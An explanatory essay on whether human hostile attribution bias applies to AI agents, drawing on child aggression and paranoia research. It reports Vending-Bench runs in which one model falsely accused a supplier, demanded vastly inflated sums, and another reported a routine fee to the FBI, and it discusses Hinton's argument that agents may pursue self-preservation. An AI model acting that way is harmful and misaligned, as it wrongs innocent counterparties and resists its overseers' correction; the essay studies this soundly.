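# Does the human tendency to see hostile intent carry over to AI agents?

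## Hostile attribution in people and threat inference in machines

Hostile attribution bias is the tendency to see an intent to harm in another person's ambiguous or harmless act. For example, someone walks past two colleagues who are laughing and concludes that they are laughing at him. Most people do this occasionally, and some do it often. Psychologists have studied the bias since about 1980, mainly in children, because the children who show it most also tend to get into more fights.

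AI systems now make judgements that look similar. Software screens requests for malicious purposes, and AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out long tasks on somebody's behalf, have begun to buy, sell and negotiate with other people's agents, so far mostly in simulations. Whether AI systems will also read malice into accidents depends on what produces the tendency in people. Psychologists have named very different causes, and some of them, such as a racing heart, plainly can't apply to a computer program, though it might well have a run of bad experiences.

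### The broken puzzle

*Children's Defensive Mindset* (Dodge, 2024) describes the classic demonstration of hostile attribution, a 1980 experiment from Dodge's doctoral work. Boys, some chronically aggressive and some not, each worked on a puzzle for a prize against an unseen competitor next door. During a break, the boy heard a recording that he took to be the competitor walking into his room and remarking on how much he had done. In one version, the voice then said it would mess the puzzle up, and a crash followed. In another, the voice offered to add a piece, and after the crash it said it hadn't meant to drop anything. In the last version, the boy heard only the remark, a pause and the crash. He lost his puzzle and his prize every time. Dodge then left him alone with what the boy believed was the competitor's half-finished puzzle, and filmed him.

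After the openly hostile voice, 47% of the aggressive boys and 40% of the others retaliated. After the friendly one, nobody did. The groups differed most when the voice gave no clue to the competitor's intent: 20% of the aggressive boys retaliated, compared with 7% of the others. Dodge writes that the aggressive boys acted as if the competitor had been hostile. This slightly overstates the result, since 20% is less than half of 47%.

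An ambiguous provocation is a harm that could be accidental or deliberate, with nothing seen or heard to show which. Researchers mostly present these provocations in stories rather than staging them. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* describes four such stories, including one about a ruined drawing and one about a taken toy. The researchers coded an answer as hostile if the child thought the other had done it on purpose ("he was jealous of my drawing") and as benign if the child thought it was an accident. About 15% of the answers were hostile. *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood* found hostile attribution in just over two-thirds of four-year-olds in a Brazilian birth cohort, and suggests that asking outright whether the character was mean may have raised the figure. Raw rates from different studies are therefore hard to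 compare, and the same caution applies when putting such questions to a language model.

The bias predicts reactive aggression, an angry response to a perceived wrong, but not proactive aggression, such as bullying for gain. Dodge counts more than 400 studies supporting the general link between the bias and aggression, which is moderate in size. However, the Brazilian four-year-olds who saw hostile intent in the stories were no more aggressive than their peers at six or seven. People who see hostile intent also do not always retaliate. Dodge reports that depressed children see it too, but they judge hitting back a bad idea and withdraw.

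A related tendency is hyperactive agency detection, seeing an agent where there is none. *Religion and Morality* gives the usual rationale, that mistaking a predator for a rustling tree did our ancestors more harm than the reverse. Hostile attribution concerns the intentions of an agent known to be present, though *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* extends the detection mechanism to cover friendly and hostile intentions as well. *I see moving people* notes heavy criticism of the idea that the mind has a dedicated device for detecting agents.

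### A cancelled delivery

Suppose a café chain's AI buying agent has ordered coffee from a supplier whose sales are also handled by an AI agent. Two hours before the van is due, the supplier's agent sends a one-line message saying the delivery cannot go ahead. The cause may be a fault, such as a broken van, stock sold twice or a bug, or it may be sabotage, perhaps because a rival chain has paid to make the cafés run out of coffee. The buyer's agent is in the same position as the boy who heard the crash. It can rebook, or it can treat the supplier as an enemy, cut it off and demand compensation.

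*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which six AI agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. One farm ships reliably, while the other is cheaper but often ships late or short. Nobody tells the buyers this, though they can learn it from experience. The benchmark scores profit, so an agent can score well whatever it believes about why the coffee was late.

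*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an older simulation in which language models ran a vending machine business by email, produced a full-blown case of hostile attribution. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model long since replaced, checked its stock once, before the goods had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It wrote to him every day, called his reply "deliberately evasive", and shortened its deadlines from thirty days to one second. Its demands reached $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50, which the supplier had sent. In another run, the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed that it had closed the business and reported the routine daily fee of two dollars to the FBI as cybercrime.

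Backlund and Petersson picked the Haiku run as one of their clearest and most worrying examples, so it cannot show how often such things happen. It also began as a bookkeeping mistake, but it still fits the definition because the model explained a harmless act by bad intent. The emails read as furious, but the text alone cannot show whether something in the model functioned as fury does in a person, or whether the model was only continuing a pattern it had learned from angry customers' complaints.

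### How an agent can be too suspicious

Before the cancellation arrives, the buyer's agent already has a prior, which is its estimate, written down or encoded in its parameters, of how likely a supplier is to do this kind of thing on purpose. If a broken van and sabotage would produce the same one-line message, the message is little help in telling them apart, and the agent's conclusion depends almost entirely on its prior. Ambiguous stories are useful to psychologists for much the same reason. They give a child little evidence of intent, so the child's interpretation mostly reflects expectations the child already had.

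An agent that estimates the probability of hostility also needs a decision threshold, the probability above which it acts as if the other party were hostile. Two agents with the same estimate can therefore act differently. If both put the chance of sabotage by a supplier at one in ten, an agent with a threshold of one in two rebooks, while an agent with a threshold of one in twenty cuts the supplier off.

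Threat inference can produce a false alarm, which treats a harmless supplier as hostile, or a miss, which treats a hostile supplier as harmless. Lowering the threshold for judging a supplier hostile reduces misses but increases false alarms. When one error does more harm than the other, the losses are asymmetric. Decision theory has a simple formula for calculating the threshold from the two losses.

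Beliefs are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often they turn out to be true. If a calibrated agent gives each of many cancellations a one-in-ten chance of being sabotage, about one in ten of them will be. A calibrated agent can still be hard to deal with, because if its threshold for acting on suspicion is low enough, it will break with many innocent suppliers. Conversely, an agent with wildly inflated estimates can seem trusting because its threshold is high.

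Dodge reports that aggressive children are better than most at spotting real hostility from slight cues but find it hard to believe in a benign intention. Either a high prior or a low threshold would produce this pattern of few misses and many false alarms, though applying these terms to the children is an inference and not Dodge's own. The puzzle experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations because it recorded only what the boys did. Dodge's story interviews come closer, since he asked boys first about the other child's intention and then about how they would respond. The aggressive boys gave a hostile explanation 25% of the time and the others 17%, so part of the difference between the groups is in how they interpret intentions. Boys said they would retaliate 60% of the time after giving a hostile explanation and 26% of the time after giving a benign one.

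### Threat inference in three kinds of system

Threat inference here means an AI system's judgement, stated or acted on, that another party means harm. The term covers very different machinery.

The simplest system for inferring threats is a filter that classifies requests as malicious or harmless. Developers train it on labelled examples, and it then scores each new request and blocks any that score above a threshold someone chose. Its prior probability of malice comes largely from the mix of malicious and harmless examples. The filter infers intent only in a loose sense, because it sorts requests by their likeness to earlier malicious ones. It can still raise too many false alarms, even though it has no grievance.

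A learning agent that models its opponent estimates how the other party will behave and revises that estimate after each dealing. A buyer in the coffee simulation that records which farm ships late is doing a simple version of this. An agent can also retaliate without modelling its opponent. Dodge links the behaviour of the boys he studied to "tit for tat", the rule of repaying each act in kind that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous. A few lines of code can play tit for tat without estimating anyone's intentions, and such a program would retaliate just as promptly for a delivery delayed by a broken van as for one delayed on purpose.

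Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared how language models and people explain someone's actions. In one story, a physician learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided, and either reports him or keeps quiet. Gemma 4 12B, a mid-sized open model, rated the physician's wish to harm the colleague about half a point to a full point lower than people did on a six-point scale. Four current Claude models also rated it lower than people did when the physician reported the colleague. In free-text answers to a parallel story about an employee at an insurance company, people named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3% of their answers, and Gemma in at most 1%. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma named such a wish in 55 to 93% of its answers.

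They also used Gemma's internal activity to estimate how strongly it represented a motive, and found no sign that it represented malice without mentioning it. But the physician had done nothing to the model or to anyone it was working for, so the result may not apply to an agent whose delivery has just fallen through.

Developers also write down how they want their models to make such judgements. In its published guidelines, Anthropic tells its model Claude that it may treat another party's AI agent with suspicion once that agent's ill intent is clear. This is a high threshold, and a buyer's agent that followed it would presumably rebook the coffee. Claude should also give businesses that build products on it the benefit of the doubt in ambiguous cases, but less of it as the possible harm grows. Another rule resembles agency detection, in that Claude should assume a live human may be present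 because wrongly assuming there is none is the riskier mistake. These guidelines describe what Anthropic intends, and training may not achieve it.

### What the disagreement is about

Dodge's book opens with Rocky, a twelve-year-old in a psychiatric hospital where Dodge was his therapist. Dodge tapped him on the shoulder from behind, and Rocky spun round and punched him in the gut. When Rocky saw who it was, he apologised and said, "You can't be too careful around here."

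Rocky may have thrown the punch because of his racing heart, fear and rage, which Dodge lists among the parts of what he calls a defensive mindset. Or he may have thrown it for the reason he gave, having learned that people who come up from behind are often dangerous and that hitting a friend is better than letting an enemy strike first. Dodge accepts both explanations, and there is little reason to choose between them in a child. The choice matters more for a machine, because it might make the same judgment without the racing heart, fear or rage.

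Few authors have directly argued whether the human tendency to see hostile intent carries over to AI agents. Psychologists write about children, decision theorists about the consequences of errors, and AI researchers about their models, so the two positions have to be pieced together from separate work. Both are compatible with people having the bias. On the emotional account, the bias requires anger, bodily arousal or threatened self-esteem, on top of an evolved "better safe than sorry" leaning, and an AI system that lacks these has no reason to share it. On the functional account, the bias is defined by what it does in a system's decisions, whatever the system is made of. It can then arise without emotion if one kind of error is worse than the other or if the system's experience is one-sided, and either could be true of a trained system.

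The accounts therefore disagree about which causes are necessary, which are sufficient, and which an AI system can have. Evidence on one of these questions is often cited to answer another. In *Effects of anger and trigger identity on triggered displaced aggression*, students who were angered and then exposed to a further trigger scored 21.1 on hostile attribution, compared with 10.8 for those exposed to the trigger without being angered and 11.4 for those angered without the trigger. Anger made a large difference when the trigger followed but little without it, so it seems insufficient by itself. The experiment did not test whether the bias can arise without anger. The emotional account needs to show that it cannot, because if anger only amplifies the bias, a machine without anger could still have it. The functional account must show that unequal consequences of different errors, or skewed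 experience, are enough to produce the bias, and that real AI systems are subject to them.

A machine might differ from a person in origin (whether evolution or training produced the disposition), mechanism (whether anger or calculation drives the judgement when the cancellation comes in), or outcome (whether the agent ends up more or less suspicious than a person would be). None of these determines the others. An insurance investigator who works out the odds before rejecting a claim has an evolved brain but is calculating. A language model trained on millions of human quarrels might have picked up something that works as anger does, even though it didn't evolve. Two copies of the same buyer's agent, one with its threshold at one in twenty and the other at one in two, share an origin and a mechanism but will treat the supplier in opposite ways.

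The buyer's agent didn't evolve, but that alone doesn't mean it won't suspect sabotage. Wu and Shi found that models saw less malice than people did, but this doesn't show that the models lack the human tendency to see hostile intent. A trusting person would also have seen less malice, and one sentence about a grudge was enough to make the models see it.

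## The case that the bias needs anger and a threatened self

A soldier who fires on a car approaching his checkpoint may be frightened, furious about a friend who died that morning, or unwilling to risk his life by assuming the driver is harmless. Around 2010, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that armed military robots could do such work without fear, anger or a need to protect themselves. He thought they could one day treat civilians better than human soldiers do.

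Several of Arkin's reasons bear on how a robot would decide that someone is an enemy. Its designers can leave out the drive for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even at the risk of its own destruction. They can also leave out anger, fear and frustration. A robot need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe and distort or ignore whatever contradicts it. Arkin cites the view that this helped cause the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, when the American warship's crew mistook it for an attacking fighter.

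Arkin also cites a 2006 US military survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About one in ten reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, which is close to hostile attribution as a general policy. But mistreatment was also nearly twice as likely among those who had seen heavy combat. Heavy combat makes people angry, but it also exposes them to strangers who really are trying to kill them, and it isn't possible to tell from the survey whether the anger or the experience explains the mistreatment.

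Removing self-preservation would mainly affect the decision threshold, though Arkin does not use the term. A robot that places no value on its own survival loses less if it fails to spot a real threat, so it can wait for better evidence before it shoots. This works only if nothing else is at risk. If a robot guarding a convoy waits, it could still endanger the soldiers, and the café chain's buying agent, which has no body to protect, could still leave the cafés without coffee.

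Scenario fulfilment is a fault in how people update their beliefs, and at least one machine has done something similar without any obvious stress. In the vending-machine simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku decided that its supplier had cheated it, then took his reply as more evasion. Arkin could reply that he said only that robots need not behave this way, and that Haiku, which learned much of its behaviour from human writing, is not the kind of robot he meant. But then the absence of fear and anger is a design choice, and Arkin has himself described experiments with robots that modelled drives such as hunger and fear.

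### Intelligence without a survival instinct

In 2019 the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a more general argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American. They think people expect intelligent machines to want power because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win social dominance. But intelligence, they argue, is only a means of pursuing goals and does not supply them. Natural selection gave animals the instincts to survive and reproduce. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. LeCun and Zador add that dominance-seeking in animals seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. For example, female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the equally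 clever males often fight for dominance.

*The Selfish Machine* illustrates this position by comparing machines with aliens. Intelligent aliens might be as selfish and power-hungry as we are, because they too would have evolved, but the machines we build would have no evolutionary history.

LeCun and Zador do not mention anger or hostile attribution, so applying their argument to the bias goes beyond what they wrote. An insult hurts partly because it lowers a person's standing, and standing affected our ancestors' chances of surviving and having children. An insult would not threaten a system that had no standing to defend. Such a system would also lack the "better safe than sorry" leaning that error management theory attributes to natural selection.

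In the blog essay *Does AI Dream of Domination?*, Exarchos (2025) writes that emotions may be quick rules of thumb that compress complicated survival calculations into impulses such as fear or disgust, and that AI systems never went through the selection that produced them. But if fear is a compressed calculation, a machine might do the full calculation and reach the same conclusion.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, restates the evolutionary argument with one exception. He expects AI systems to develop instincts for self-preservation only if people let them evolve by blind natural selection. Dan Hendrycks thinks the race between AI developers already amounts to natural selection. Boudry replies by comparing AI development to breeding domestic animals, because designers decide which systems to keep and they favour friendly, obedient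 ones. But selection by people will remove suspicion only if people don't want it. Breeders have also produced guard dogs, and a company might well prefer a buying agent that is hard to cheat.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the claim that a machine needs evolution to care about survival. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Such an agent would have something to protect, but it would protect itself because it had worked out that it should, without rage or wounded pride. Someone who holds the emotional account can therefore accept Hinton's point and still deny that machines share the human bias, but they need evidence that rage and wounded pride are what produce the bias in people.

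### From a cancelled delivery to an accusation

Suppose the café chain's buyer is a human manager who receives the one-line message cancelling the coffee. On the emotional account, the message makes her angry and her heart beats faster. Her attention narrows to whatever looks hostile, such as the curt wording, and she overlooks the supplier's two years of reliable deliveries.

Strong emotion also disrupts careful thought. Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues (2019), in *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited*, suggest that people in this state interpret situations automatically, guided by hostile beliefs about others that they formed through bad experiences early in life. *Effects of anger and trigger identity on triggered displaced aggression* draws on a related theory, in which anger activates a network of memories linked to aggression, so that hostile explanations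 come to mind more easily than innocent ones.

Blaming the supplier also protects the manager's self-esteem. If she believes a rival paid the supplier to sabotage her, she doesn't have to accept part of the blame for ordering too late or picking an unreliable firm.

Once she believes it was sabotage, she has a new reason to be angry. Bodily arousal may last only 10 to 20 minutes on its own, but brooding keeps the anger going. *Hostile Attribution Bias and Anger Rumination* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which hostile attribution predicted angry brooding six months later.

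Quan and colleagues' own survey of 600 Chinese undergraduates found that those who were quick to anger also saw more hostile intent in short stories, such as one about a stranger cutting into a coffee-shop queue. The correlation was moderate, at 0.34. In their statistical model, an angry temperament leads to hostile interpretations. But a survey taken at a single time cannot establish which comes first, and in the theory they rely on, hostile interpretations also make people angry.

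Anger might also lead to aggression with hardly any attribution of intent. Verhoef et al. (2021) suggest that a highly aroused child may respond to an apparently hostile gesture with automatic aggression and very little reflection. Rocky's punch may have been such a response, since it landed before he saw who was behind him.

According to Verhoef and colleagues, the manager's anger makes her rely on hostile beliefs she had already formed from experience, so her suspicion does not come from anger alone.

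### What happens when experimenters make people angry

To show that anger comes before the hostile interpretation, researchers have to induce the anger themselves. In *Negative Feelings Exacerbate Hostile Attributions of Intent in Highly Aggressive Boys*, Orobio de Castro, Slot and colleagues (2003) studied 29 highly aggressive boys in special education, and 12 moderately aggressive and 16 nonaggressive boys in regular education. As the paper's title states, negative feelings made the highly aggressive boys' hostile attributions worse. This supports the emotional account, although the groups were small. The researchers also assumed that the boys already tended to see hostile intent, and asked whether a bad emotional state increased that tendency.

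*Effects of anger* began by testing the same idea in 47 adult students. About half wrote about a recent experience that had made them angry, and the others wrote about a product description or the definition of a word. The first group's anger rose from 1.6 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale. The angry group then rated hostile explanations of six ambiguous situations as substantially more likely than the other group did, but they were not reliably more inclined to retaliate.

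The people in the six situations had not caused the students' anger, so the students seem to have carried it over from the events they had written about. But writing about being wronged could also have put a fresh example of bad intent in their minds, which could raise their estimates of hostility whether or not they still felt angry. The experiment cannot rule this out, because the comparison group had not written about anything unpleasant. The paper cites earlier findings that anger leads to more hostile inferences than sadness does, which suggests that the effect does not come from bad moods in general.

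In the main experiment, with 85 students, neither anger nor a later trigger had much effect alone. The procedure makes this better evidence for the emotional account than the scores alone suggest. Each student first worked on a hard problem. An assistant then wrote to them by computer, and either told them that they had scored above average or called their answer groundless and sneered that he had expected participants of a better standard. Next the students listed the qualities an astronaut needs, and a different assistant marked their answers. Some received middling marks and a bland comment. The others received the trigger, which was low marks and a remark that they should have done better. This provocation was ambiguous, because low marks may be an honest judgement or a petty one.

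Students who had not been insulted took the low marks calmly. They scored 9.8 for hostile attribution towards the second assistant without low marks, and only a point higher with them. When the same low marks followed an insult, hostile attribution was about twice as high, though the second assistant had behaved identically in both cases. Insulted students who received middling marks saw little hostility in him, but he had done little that needed explaining.

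The questionnaire had five items, each scored from 1 to 7, so totals could range from 5 to 35. The insulted students with low marks averaged 21.1, just above the midpoint of 20. Even these angry students were, on average, about as ready to reject a hostile explanation as to accept it. The calm students scored above the minimum of 5, so they showed some hostile attribution without having been insulted.

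In a further experiment, the researchers insulted all 82 students and varied who gave the low marks. They had first sorted the students into groups, supposedly by personality and taste in paintings. Hostile attribution scores averaged 12.7 when the low marks came from a member of the student's own group and 20.2 when they came from a member of the other group. Without low marks, the scores were about 9 for both. Every student had received the same kind of insult, so the anger it caused does not explain why outsiders seemed more hostile. Perhaps a slight from an outsider threatens a person's pride more. Or the students may have expected worse of outsiders, which would be a difference in their priors.

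Puzzo, Hamid‐Saifullah and colleagues (2026) tested the attention step more directly in *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*. They gave 67 adults two tests of bias. In one, participants watched a rapid series of faces and reported whether they had seen angry ones. In the other, they rated how well words such as "inconsiderate" or "accidental" fitted ambiguous situations. Then 53 of them played a reaction game against a supposed opponent and chose how loud and long a blast of unpleasant noise he would receive if he lost. The opponent's blasts grew harsher over the game.

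When provocation was high, people who both noticed angry faces and favoured hostile interpretations gave the harshest blasts. Neither bias had a clear effect alone, and when provocation was low, even the combination did not predict how harsh the blasts were. This fits the idea that provocation brings out a disposition that otherwise has little effect. But Puzzo and colleagues did not measure how angry the players became, and they measured hostile interpretations before the game began, so their result shows how provocation affects the behaviour of people who already have the bias, not whether it makes anyone more biased. The provocation was also fairly weak, raising the average chosen volume only from 3.5 to 3.9 on a ten-point scale.

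### The part played by self-esteem

There is less evidence that the bias protects self-esteem. Psychologists use the term "threatened egotism" for the idea that people become aggressive when someone challenges their high opinion of themselves. *Effects of anger* describes research that fits this idea. Albert Reijntjes and colleagues found that participants who received strongly negative feedback and could not answer back were aggressive towards people who had done nothing to them, especially members of an ethnic minority. But a person can lash out at a bystander without believing that the bystander meant any harm, so these results do not establish hostile attribution.

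An experiment that Dodge and Somberg published in 1987 is more directly relevant because it concerned threats to the self. Verhoef and colleagues cite it and the 2003 study of aggressive boys as evidence that inducing negative emotions makes hostile attribution more severe.

Anger and injured self-esteem are hard to separate because the easiest way to make a student angry in a laboratory is to insult his work. The sneering assistant angered students and hurt their self-esteem at the same time. Having students write about an angry memory comes closer to testing anger alone, but many of those memories are presumably of insults. An experiment could better separate the two by making some people angry about something that doesn't reflect on them, such as the mistreatment of a stranger, and lowering other people's self-esteem without giving them anyone to blame.

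Anger and a threatened self might not occur together in an AI system. For instance, an agent whose operator rewards it for a good reputation could have an incentive to blame a supplier for a failed delivery, even if it has nothing like anger.

### What the meta-analysis measured

Verhoef and colleagues combined 219 results from 111 studies of children and adolescents, with 29,272 participants. The more aggressive children saw more hostile intent than the others. The average gap was about a third of a standard deviation (an effect size of 0.33), which is small by the usual conventions. The gap varied widely between studies, and Verhoef and colleagues tested whether emotional engagement explained some of the variation.

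Verhoef and colleagues had no direct measure of the children's emotions, so they used the way each study presented the provocation as a stand-in. The link between hostile attribution and aggression had a very large effect size, 1.33, when children dealt with a real peer in person, compared with 0.23 to 0.44 when they read, heard or watched stories. The researchers conclude that the link is stronger in emotionally engaging situations.

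The figure for real peers comes from only three results in two studies, with 57 children between them. The results for stories don't consistently track emotional engagement either. Children who read the stories themselves showed a stronger link (0.44) than those who watched them on video (0.23), though a video of a boy wrecking another's work would presumably be at least as engaging as a page of text. In one study, children played a racing game against a supposed peer, and the effect size was 0.36, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Verhoef and colleagues also tried to assess all the possible influences together, but found that they overlapped too much to separate.

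Even if the conclusion is right, it does not show that anger causes hostile attribution. The link between attribution and aggression might be stronger in live encounters because aggressive children become more suspicious when they are upset, or because other children become more trusting when they can see a real face. Live encounters might also reveal children's existing suspicions better than stories do. Verhoef and colleagues point out that a paper questionnaire may feel like a school test, which could make children reluctant to give answers that adults would dislike.

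The experiments that deliberately upset children could have helped to decide between these explanations. But from those experiments, Verhoef and colleagues used only the measurements taken before the children were upset. This was reasonable, because they wanted comparable data on how attribution and aggression normally go together. However, it means the meta-analysis does not prove that anger produces the bias.

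One result from Verhoef and colleagues does not fit the emotional account well. They expected the bias to be more strongly linked to reactive aggression, the angry kind, than to aggression in general, but found effect sizes of 0.36 and 0.33, which are not reliably different. They suggest this is because many of the children whom studies classed as generally aggressive were probably reactive too. *The Association Between Emotion, Social Information Processing, and Aggressive Behavior*, a systematic review, found that emotion overlaps substantially with the way people interpret others, but there were too few suitable studies to say how each affects the other.

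### The argument in full

Pieced together from these sources, the emotional account runs as follows.

1. Anger, bodily arousal and threats to self-esteem make people more likely to see hostile intent in an ambiguous provocation.
2. The bias consists of these states at work. A person or machine without them may misjudge someone's intentions, but that is an ordinary mistake and a different thing from the bias.
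3. People have these states because natural selection gave them lives and social standing to protect.
4. AI systems did not evolve in this way, and nobody has to build such states into them.
5. AI systems therefore have no reason to share the human bias.

The experiments support the first premise well for anger and less well for self-esteem. The third premise is plausible, though little of the research described here tests it. The fourth is true of a robot that engineers design from scratch, but less certain for language models, which might have learned something that functions like anger from human writing.

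**The second premise is the weakest.** It assumes that whatever amplifies the bias is an essential part of it. Drinking makes drivers more likely to crash, but sober drivers crash too. Similarly, evidence that an insult increases hostile attribution does not show that the attribution disappears without anger.

Anger can make people resist evidence, but so can a strong prior belief. A defender of the premise could say that calm mistakes are different because evidence corrects them. A manager who calmly suspects sabotage will change her mind when she sees a photograph of the broken van, while a furious manager will say that the supplier faked it. This difference is real, and Arkin's worry about scenario fulfilment is much the same. But someone who starts out nearly certain that suppliers are dishonest may also think the photograph is fake, however calm he is.

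The defender could instead make the premise true by definition, by reserving the word "bias" for suspicion that comes from anger. The conclusion would then follow, but it would no longer be useful to the café chain, because a buying agent that drops innocent suppliers does the same damage whatever psychologists call its reasoning.

Most of the research also counts against the second premise, because it uses stories. Verhoef and colleagues took almost 98% of their results from studies in which children answered questions about imaginary incidents. No one had actually provoked these children, yet the aggressive ones still saw more hostile intent than the others did. A defender of the emotional account can reply that the aggressive children learned to see hostile intent in earlier quarrels, when they were angry. That may well be true, but anger would then explain only how the habit began. A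 machine might learn the same habit from a record of other people's quarrels.

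## The case that the bias is a way of inferring, not a feeling

On the functional account, a person who sees malice in an accident has drawn that conclusion as people ordinarily do. The conclusion depends on what they expected, what they saw, and how much they let the evidence change their expectations. If any of these is skewed, the conclusion will be too, whether or not the person is angry.

The most precise evidence for this comes from research on paranoia in adults. Psychologists define paranoia as an unfounded belief that others intend to harm you. It ranges from passing suspicions, which many healthy people have, to delusions of persecution.

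### A game for fifty cents

Much of this research uses the dictator game. One player, the dictator, decides how to split some money with a second player, the receiver, who has to accept the decision. The receiver then rates how much the dictator wanted to earn more and how much the dictator wanted to reduce the receiver's earnings. A dictator who keeps everything may be greedy or spiteful, and the receiver can't tell which from the payment alone. The game is therefore an ambiguous provocation, with a small amount of real money at stake.

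Raihani and Bell (2017), in *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, gave 3,229 people an online questionnaire about paranoid thoughts. At least five days later, 2,397 of them took part in a game in which a dictator either split 50 cents equally or kept it all. About half were receivers, and the others watched a game between two strangers. Both groups then rated the dictator's motives.

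Most players thought the dictators were greedy, rating their self-interest at 72.5 on average and their intent to harm at 20.5, on scales from 1 to 100. The more paranoid players rated intent to harm higher, even when the dictator had shared the money equally. A large difference in paranoia (two standard deviations) affected ratings of intent to harm at least as much as whether the dictator had been fair. But paranoia had no clear overall effect on ratings of self-interest, so the more paranoid players were not simply more cynical about everything.

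Raihani and Bell also varied how the dictators got the money. Some withheld it from the receiver, while others took money the receiver already had. Less paranoid players saw more intent to harm in taking than in withholding. The most paranoid players distinguished less between the two, as if they had largely made up their minds already.

The watchers provide the strongest evidence against the emotional account. Raihani and Bell expected paranoia to matter most when people lost their own money, but it had the same effect on people who were only watching, even though no one had insulted them or taken anything from them. They conclude that paranoia involves a negative view of other people in general, and not only an exaggerated sense of personal threat. In decision theory terms, this looks like a high prior for hostility. However, they didn't measure anger, and a watcher might be angry on someone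 else's behalf. They also didn't ask about past mistreatment, so some of the suspicious players may have had good reasons for their views.

### Anxiety, worry and sensitivity to others

In *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference*, Barnby, Deeley and colleagues (2020) extended the game to several rounds and measured some feelings directly. Each player faced three dictators for six rounds each, with ten pence at stake in every round. One dictator always took half, one always took everything, and one did either at random. In the second of two experiments, 885 players also completed questionnaires on anxiety, worry and interpersonal sensitivity (roughly, how much other people's behaviour and opinions affect someone).

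Paranoia again predicted higher ratings for intent to harm but not for self-interest. Anxiety and worry had no detectable effect on either rating, although anxious and worried people tended to be more paranoid. Interpersonal sensitivity was linked to slightly lower ratings of harm, but this link disappeared when the researchers left paranoia out of the analysis. The "fragile inner-self" part of the interpersonal sensitivity questionnaire, which is close to the threatened self in the emotional account, had no clear effect either.

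Barnby and colleagues still think anxiety and worry probably play some part in paranoia, partly because a clinical trial found that treating worry reduced paranoia. They suggest that these feelings may keep paranoid beliefs going between encounters without affecting each judgement. What a player feels just before a round may also matter more than how anxious they usually are, but the researchers measured current anxiety only after the game. They did not measure anger, which has the best experimental support of the feelings in the emotional account.

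Players also saw less intent to harm in the greediest dictator if they met him first than if they had first met a fair one. They seem to have judged each dictator against what they had come to expect. But a disappointed player may feel more hurt, so the emotional account can explain this result too.

### A model of the suspicious player

Barnby, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent*, used ratings from 1,754 players of this game to work out what each player would have to believe in order to give them. Their model assumes that players follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. A player starts with some belief in every combination of nine levels of harmful intent (*h*) and nine levels of self-interest (*s*). After each payment, the player revises these beliefs:

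new belief in (*h*, *s*) ∝ chance that such a dictator would make this payment × old belief in (*h*, *s*)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled so that they add up to one. The researchers fitted six numbers to each player:

- the level of harmful intent the player expects at the start, and how uncertain the player is about it;
- the level of self-interest the player expects at the start, and how uncertain the player is about that;
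- policy uncertainty, which is how loosely the player thinks a dictator's actions reflect the dictator's motives;
- a learning rate, which is how far the player's conclusions about one dictator carry over to the next.

Policy uncertainty is the least familiar of these. Suppose, to simplify, that dictators are either hostile or harmless, and that a player thinks one in five is hostile. The player also thinks hostile dictators take everything 90% of the time and harmless ones 30%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a dictator is hostile rises from 20% to 43% if the dictator takes everything, and falls to 3% if the dictator shares. Doubling the policy uncertainty in the model's formula makes both actions less informative, so the probability rises only to 32% if the dictator takes everything and falls only to 9% if the dictator shares. A player with high policy uncertainty is therefore slower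 to conclude that a dictator is either hostile or harmless.

Of the uncertainties in the model, policy uncertainty was most strongly linked to paranoia. After controlling for the other parameters, the researchers found that more paranoid players also expected more harmful intent at the start. Their average learning rate was no different, but their judgements of harmful intent depended less on earlier dictators.

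A café manager with these settings would suspect her supplier from the start and think two years of punctual deliveries revealed little about his motives. She could be calm and still overlook the same evidence as an angry manager.

When Barnby and colleagues used the model to simulate players, it reproduced the main results of the experiments. It typically assigned a probability of about 7% to the pair of ratings a player chose, compared with about 1% for a random guess among the 81 combinations. But it fitted the more paranoid players less well, and their ratings are the ones that most need explaining. It also could not distinguish a player who thinks dictators are erratic from one who gives erratic ratings, which makes the result for policy uncertainty harder to interpret.

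### Paranoia and packs of cards

If paranoia comes from the way people learn, it might show up even when they have nobody to suspect. In *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating*, Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues (2020) tested this with three decks of cards. In the main version, the decks won 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Players knew that the best deck might change, and it did whenever they had chosen it in nine out of ten turns. Halfway through, the chances of winning moved closer together without warning, to 80%, 40% and 20%, which made it harder to tell bad luck from a real change.

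Paranoid players more often abandoned a deck just after it had won. In the online experiments, they did so 12% of the time, compared with 6% for the others. Reed and colleagues modeled players' beliefs about each deck and about how often the decks change. According to the model, paranoid players expected more change from the start and mistook chance results for signs of it. The researchers suggest that the same habit could lead someone to start seeing a friend as an enemy.

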